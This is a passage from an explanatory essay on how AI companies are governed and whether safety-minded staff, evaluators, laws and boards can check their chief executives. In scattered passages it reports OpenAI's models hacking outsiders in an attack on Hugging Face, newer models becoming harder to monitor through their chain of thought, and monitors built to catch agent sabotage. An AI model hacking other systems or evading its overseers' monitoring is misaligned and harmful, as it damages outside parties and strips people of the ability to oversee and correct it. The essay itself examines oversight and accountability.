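This is an important change in who can remove the trustees. Under the earlier design, a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust without its consent. Fried called this a kill switch and thought it made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared that investors would remove them wouldn't go too far. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei and his colleagues now have that power over the people who are supposed to supervise them. Public investors, who might have pushed for faster growth, can't use it without their support.

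An alliance of founders and employees also brought Altman back at OpenAI. His allies had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff will have a formal vote. Amodei would survive an attempt by the trust's directors to fire him if most of his co-founders and enough of the staff supported him. But he would be at risk of being fired if the staff thought he had become reckless, which constrains a company that recruits people by promising to be careful.

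No public record shows the trust ever overruling Amodei. It may never have needed to, since it has had little reason to disagree with a chief executive who delays his own models. Its authority would grow if he and enough of the other founders left.

### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis is the only head of a leading laboratory who has a boss. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never announced who was on it. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they didn't think a single company should control a technology as powerful as AGI. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a group of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

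Google's refusal is the clearest example of somebody overruling the head of an AI laboratory. It also shows that a strong check need not make a company safer, because Alphabet could stop Hassabis from releasing a dangerous model but could also order him to release one he wanted to hold back.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares but has around 60 percent of the votes. The directors could in principle fire him, but he could then replace them. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending his extra votes or giving the company an independent chairman, but these proposals have failed every time because he votes against them.

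Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. He founded it as a public benefit corporation, and Fan and Nguyen group it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures reflected concern about safety. But CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status the year before without announcing it. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Such a committee would be useful at a company where directors can overrule the head, but at xAI Musk could choose its members.

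Governments have changed Musk's plans when his own directors didn't. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualized images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, British and Californian officials opened investigations, and within days X said it would restrict the feature. The harm was visible and officials could point to laws against it, but neither is likely to be true of a dangerous model that a company uses only in-house.

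### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's models before other outsiders know about them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, comparing them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

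| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Four organizations |
| What they can look at | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope |
| Can the company block a report? | No | No, they publish independently |
| Can it remove anything? | Yes, through narrow redactions | Yes, confidential information |
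| Can it ask for a delay? | Not among the announced rights | Yes |

METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but OpenAI has let in more organizations, and four groups are harder to charm or mislead than one. The scope of each review also matters a great deal. If OpenAI asked an evaluator to study one model's honesty, the evaluator might never see how the company guards another model's weights.

When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research, it found that even narrow redactions can remove a lot of information, though it was at least free to tell readers about the redactions.

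METR has less power than a bank examiner, who reports to a regulator that can fine the bank or stop it from doing business. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that the board, the press or a legislator acts on it. Neither company's evaluators have yet publicly changed a decision by its chief executive, though the program at OpenAI is only a few weeks old. Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, and no federal law prevents either from asking them to leave.

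### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

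1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, in training and in use, and that keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from everyone above and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

This is a sensible design, borrowed more or less from how large companies audit their accounts. But a company that publishes false accounts can be fined and its executives can go to prison, while the Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

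The fourth layer is also weakest at Meta and xAI, where it is needed most. The chief executive's votes decide who sits on the board at both companies, so a committee that opposed Zuckerberg or Musk might not last long.

The Accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan's model of the race predicts that it won't slow the companies down. The Accord mentions only that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

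The Accord may still have some effect, because a public signature makes it easier for a director, an employee or a journalist to ask where the audit is. A chief executive can ignore the question, though he will want to have an answer if he cares about his reputation.

### Government tests and laws

Governments have tested some models before release, but usually with the companies' permission. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The agreements let the institute report problems and suggest fixes, but not forbid a release.

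The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company could lose many customers as a result, but this wouldn't stop an American company from training the model or using it for its own research, which is when automated AI research would happen.

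California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Such a fine can embarrass a company, but it would hardly affect whether the company releases a flagship model.

Congress could give the federal government a real veto. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a federal testing program before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The waiting period that Amodei wants would also need a new law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, and its chances don't look good while the president is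 telling companies to police themselves.

### California against OpenAI

California has acted without waiting for Congress. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, arguing that inadequate safeguards made such an attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

The state is in a better position than Musk was. It sued four months after the event, so it shouldn't have his problem with deadlines, and it isn't a competitor with a grudge. A *New York Times* report of September 29 may also help its case. According to Basu's summary of the report, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. If the state can prove that in court, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

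A judge can order a company to change what it does, and executives who disobey risk being held in contempt. But such cases can take years. Musk first sued OpenAI more than two years before the verdict. OpenAI released two versions of Astra in the four months between the attack and California's complaint. A court can punish a company for an accident and make its leaders more careful, but it is a poor defense against a mistake that nobody can undo.

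### Overruling a determined chief executive

Suppose the head of each company decided to put a model in charge of its own research, against the advice of the safety staff. Google's owners could stop Hassabis by the next morning. Nobody inside Meta or SpaceX could overrule Zuckerberg or Musk for long. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could legally fire Altman or Amodei, but whether the firing lasted would depend on how many staff accepted it and, at Anthropic, also on the other founders.

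The evaluators could warn people if they found out in time and the company hadn't asked them to leave. Critics could quote the Accord. But both safeguards depend on the consent of the chief executive they are meant to restrain, so they can't stop him if he has decided to go ahead. They can help a chief executive who wants to be careful prove it to his rivals.

The heads of AI companies are subject to state power like everyone else. OpenAI could not restructure without the approval of two attorneys general, which gave them a lot of influence. AI companies do not yet need any American official's approval to train a new model or use it to work on the next one. Until they do, the people best placed to stop Altman or Amodei quickly are their own employees, who have already decided one such fight by threatening to quit.

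## Whether safety-minded staff can steer a company from inside

OpenAI's employees got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to quit, but they were defending a popular boss and the sale of their own shares. Staff who want a company to spend more on safety, or to hold back a profitable model, are asking for something that managers, investors and many of their colleagues may not want. People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about whether to take jobs at these companies and try to steer them from inside.

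### What staff can do

The least confrontational way to influence an AI company is to do its safety research. Researchers who find an easy way to detect when a model is lying don't have to win an argument about priorities, because the people training the model will probably be glad to use it.

Other staff run the tests that a model must pass before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did badly on two of them. But testers have power only as long as managers heed their warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats asked about two OpenAI employees. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, the two had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could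 ship on time.

Researchers with scarce skills can bargain, because a company that loses them also loses what they know, perhaps to a competitor. They can tell outsiders what is happening inside the company, which is useful because journalists, legislators and evaluators often don't know what to ask. They can also resign. A resignation may attract attention and deprives the company of a good researcher, but the person who leaves can no longer do the research, run the tests or see what the company is doing.

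### The case for joining

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a modest version of this case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company in a great hurry, where the leaders don't take misalignment seriously but about ten employees do. Those ten can't delay a release, but they have a little computing power and can introduce safety measures that don't get in their colleagues' way, such as software that watches the company's AI agents for signs of sabotage. If such measures prevent a good share of disasters, it matters a lot whether a company has ten such people or none.

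OpenAI has provided some evidence that safety measures that need few resources can work. According to Constantin, the company said in late October that its new monitors, run on a replay of July's events, had flagged the attack on Hugging Face more than 30 hours ahead, which is plenty of time to switch off some agents. The replay was easier than real life because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The episode also slightly weakens Shlegeris's argument, because better monitoring seems to be roughly what the two employees had wanted, and they didn't get it until after the disaster.

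Supporters of joining also argue that if careful people refuse these jobs, less careful people will take them. On this view, a candidate should compare herself with whoever the company would hire instead. Suppose she would find six of every ten dangerous faults in a model, and the next-best candidate would find five. Hiring her then means the company catches one more fault in every ten. Any harm she does by helping the company is also smaller by this measure, since someone else would have provided most of that help.

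OpenAI's record gives mixed evidence on whether safety-minded staff can steer a company from inside. Many safety researchers left in 2024, but the company was later able to recruit others whom the field respected, including a founding member of Apollo Research and a team leader from Britain's AI Security Institute. It fired both of them and a colleague this autumn.

Safety measures that need few resources may also stop working as models improve. Many of them rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than it would like. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that no such measure can align a superintelligence, so ten people inside a company building one should quit and campaign for a treaty.

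### The case against

Safety research can speed up the company that pays for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew largely out of safety research. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT, which brought enormous amounts of money into AI.

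Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that someone would have found such a simple technique fairly soon anyway, so avoiding it would have gained little time, and that researchers needed it before they could study harder alignment problems. He is probably right that others would have found it. But safety work can still make today's agents easier to sell. A researcher who stops an agent from lying to its users removes one of the main reasons businesses don't buy it. People who worry about this can choose work that does less to increase sales, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or testing for secret loyalties.

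Another objection is that safety staff make a company look safer than it is. If regulators and customers relax because a famous researcher works there, but the researcher has little effect on what the company does, hiring them may do more harm than good. But outsiders can't easily tell a strong safety team from a weak one. A company with second-rate safety staff could still publish a safety framework and put a head of safety on television, so if good researchers stayed away, the company's safety would suffer more than its reputation.

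Safety staff can also make their employer look worse. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's criticism of Anthropic while leading alignment science there.

Pay and colleagues may also change how safety-minded staff think. An employee whose savings are mostly in the company's shares has a financial motive to believe that the company is doing the right thing. Coxon avoided this by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China. People who hear every day that the competition is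 worse can persuade themselves to accept decisions they would otherwise oppose.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave up more, at least for a while. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. So not everyone will stay silent for money. But such cases are weak evidence about the people who stayed, because people usually don't notice when their opinions slowly drift toward their company's. A new employee could guard against this by writing down what would make her resign. Anthropic made a similar commitment as a company when it promised to pause, but it later rewrote the promise.

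Public cases are the best evidence on whether insiders have much influence, but they give a distorted picture. People mostly write open letters after private persuasion has failed or when they want to influence someone outside the company, so cases where a manager listened tend to stay private.

### The departures that founded Anthropic

Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. The group, which included people who had built GPT-3, agreed with OpenAI's leaders that larger models would be far more capable, and OpenAI's charter already committed it to safety. The disagreement was about how seriously the company took that commitment and whether the departing staff trusted the people in charge. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's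 vision, and that people who disagree should pursue their own.

The departure of Amodei and his colleagues had little visible effect on OpenAI's course, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after they founded Anthropic. They probably influenced OpenAI more from outside. OpenAI copied Anthropic's safety framework in 2023 and, by Sutskever's account, its board discussed putting them in charge of OpenAI. Anthropic also became OpenAI's strongest competitor, and that competition may have made both companies hurry.

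Few employees can follow the example of Amodei's group. They left when a serious competitor needed far less money than it does now, and they took rare knowledge with them. Sutskever has about $8 billion for Safe Superintelligence, but forecasters don't expect the company to have a frontier model until 2031.

### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI did not deliver the promised computing power, according to Fortune (2024).

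Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

OpenAI's managers had publicly agreed to the team's main request before the dispute started, so Leike was asking them to keep a promise. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how many chips the team had, and the team had no way to enforce the agreement. An employee who wins a commitment like this should probably also ask who will check that the company keeps it.

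Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman defended the company's record, saying it had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and called for international governance before such calls were popular. Later that month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, a step the resignations may have hastened. Altman was a member until September, and the committee can now veto releases. Leike went to Anthropic.

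That summer Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research on the risks (Fortune, 2024). In October Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on preparing for AGI, left after more than six years. He complained that the limits on what he could publish were getting tighter (Fortune, 2024), and thought people would believe his warnings more readily if he didn't work in the industry. Lawfare concluded that the departures made it harder to see the previous year's boardroom fight as ordinary corporate politics.

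OpenAI has continued to rearrange its safety staff. After the attack on Hugging Face, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports OpenAI's reply that it had only changed one leader. There is a decent case for splitting up such a team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team can become somewhere "warnings go to be filed", whereas specialists in biology or hacking may be more useful alongside the engineers. But specialists placed there may find it harder to say no to a manager who wants the model finished quickly.

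### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter on the right to warn about AI, which seven of them signed by name. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

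The signers asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can criticize the company openly
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had effectively granted the first request a few weeks earlier. Under its exit agreements, departing staff had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. When the press found out in May, OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI also said it already had an anonymous hotline. It never accepted the fourth request, and hardly any company would.

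Some readers wanted to know exactly what the signers were warning about. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but noted that the harms from language models had so far "been funnier than they have been terrifying". That complaint was reasonable in 2024, though it would be strange now.

OpenAI did become more open about its rules. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found that it was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. California then passed a law in 2025 protecting some AI whistleblowers. The letter probably helped, but a California bill had included such protections before anyone signed the letter. Newspaper reports about the exit agreements may have helped as much.

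### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without Amodei's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies published a letter, quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, that asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands.

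Altman had already agreed, at least in public. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons themselves, and to have researchers with security clearances monitor the military's use of them. But Altman was negotiating his own agreement as he made those statements, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarizing *The Atlantic*. He announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by about then.

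The staff most wanted the companies to refuse together, but OpenAI signed, which left Anthropic alone. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had few other suppliers. Altman said the agreement respected both restrictions, and OpenAI soon added more explicit wording on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. The letter may therefore have improved the contract, though it didn't prevent it.

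By March, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had signed. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, left over the dispute. According to The Decoder, more than 100 AI employees at Google had written separately to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Dean had already supported Anthropic's position, so he was one of the managers most likely to agree.

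### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28, 2026, a week after news of the attack on Hugging Face. In it, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

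Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explains how the organizers got so many signatures. They asked for preparations for a slowdown rather than the slowdown itself. They used the new word "pacing" instead of "pause", a word many people in the industry dislike, and they didn't spell out that AI might kill everyone. This allowed employees with very different opinions about the danger to sign. He also reproduces one person's estimate of the share of each company's employees who signed on the first day.

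| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include many people who don't work on models, so the shares of researchers who signed are probably higher. Even so, at least nine out of ten Anthropic employees hadn't signed a fairly mild letter that their chief executive supported.

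Management did not need much persuading to support the letter. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. Anthropic had said in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also asked the government to act, so the companies could endorse the letter without giving anything up.

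The letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI was easy to criticize. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Nate Soares thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing would close it at once. Mowshowitz thought Soares's criticism was too harsh, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

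The letter had less support at companies controlled by one person. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but on the same day Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Mowshowitz noticed hardly any support from xAI.

The White House has since agreed to talks with China and drawn up its Accord, but the attack on Hugging Face would have pushed officials toward both even without the letter. The letter may have had more effect on what the companies expected of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company slows down only if it thinks a rival will match it. Amodei could now see from the letter that the people running OpenAI's research were worried too, and six weeks later he published his essay on pacing.

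Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing" in this sense, according to the letter she and two colleagues published after OpenAI fired them.

### One resignation

Coxon posted on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies. He had no team, petition or specific demand, but more than 100 million people saw his post within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation.

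Amodei published his pacing essay four days later. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Pachocki had published his own call for restraint two days before it, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons. Neither company stopped building. A resignation like this can increase the pressure on everybody for a few weeks, which helps if a bill or proposal is ready. The next employee to resign over AI risk will probably get much less attention.

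### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

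OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", though it gave no details. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' phones and found that they had been exchanging disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, so the company had some reason to worry about secrecy.

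Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything, and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* they give a separate explanation for each of them. They say Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni, they say, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and believed senior people supported his work. By their account, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

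The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says they were clear, and the researchers say the company was developing them "in real time". OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policy that applied that summer. Disappearing messages don't settle the dispute, because people use them both to hide leaks and to protect their privacy. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and this dispute is a good example.

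In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The evaluators OpenAI let in that November included METR and Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research. This counts against the worst interpretation, that OpenAI fired the three to end such cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the remaining staff are now afraid to talk to those evaluators.

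OpenAI has had similar disputes. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI was really punishing him for a memo to the board about the company's poor security. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

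OpenAI may have been right in any of these cases. But safety staff who want to raise a concern don't know the facts either, and they will remember that the people who raised one lost their jobs.

### What the law protects

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has added some protection for AI workers since January 2026.

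| | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Other employees and outside contractors |
| Whom they tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to look into it | Journalists, the public, other companies, outside evaluators |
| What it is about | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Other risky decisions that break no law |

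The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers. These include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The employee needs reasonable grounds for believing the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right.

If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and tell the directors about these concerns at least once a quarter.

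SB 53 would probably have protected the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring, if risk was part of their job and the danger was serious enough. But it would not have required the executives to take their advice. The law would have done little for Coxon, who trained models and spoke to the public. Korbak and his colleagues did have jobs that covered risk, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. OpenAI would also argue that it fires anyone who mishandles its secrets.

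Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, and since August 2026 European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also cover former employees and contractors. None of these measures gives a researcher a general right to warn the public about something dangerous but legal.

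A court also can't restore the researcher's chance to test the company's models, because the company will have released several more by the time she wins.

### Studies of staff pressure

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, reviewed six years of campaigning by AI workers and researchers. He attributed its successes to a shared culture and high demand for a small number of skilled people, and warned that both could weaken.

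A well-known case of staff pressure is Project Maven, under which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its ban on weapons in 2025.

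Staff who raise concerns usually have less success. In *It's About Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved, because they feared for their jobs or the company had no incentive to change. Most of these people had never worked at a frontier AI company, where researchers are harder to replace. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though the embedded evaluators could.

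### When staff get their way

Staff have succeeded most clearly when many of them acted together and the company couldn't easily replace them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, and the board gave in within days. The Superalignment team had famous leaders but few members, and it didn't get the chips it was promised. About 100 of OpenAI's thousands of employees objected to the Pentagon's terms, and the company signed with some conditions.

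Staff influence also depends on how much the company would lose to competitors by agreeing. Google could easily afford to lose Project Maven. OpenAI and Anthropic lost nothing by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*, because it asked for rules that would bind everyone. Staff who ask their company to stop alone want a promise that Anthropic's leaders decided in February not to make. Even if they succeed, a competitor may carry on the work, as happened with Maven. Staff are more likely to succeed, and do more good, when they ask for something that competitors would also accept.

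A small group can still get a measure adopted if it requires little sacrifice, or provide an idea that managers later use, as Wang did. A few people can also influence legislators with hardly any bargaining power, as the 13 signers of the 2024 letter did. But these efforts have worked best when some managers already agreed. Employees have rarely forced a reluctant chief executive to accept a large sacrifice for safety.

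Safety-minded staff may not keep their bargaining power. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research and development work. As that share grows, a company will lose less when its researchers quit, so the threat to quit, which worked in 2023, may not work in 2028. Staff who want outside evaluators, protected channels for warnings or a guaranteed share of computing power should ask for them in writing now, while the company still needs people to train its models.
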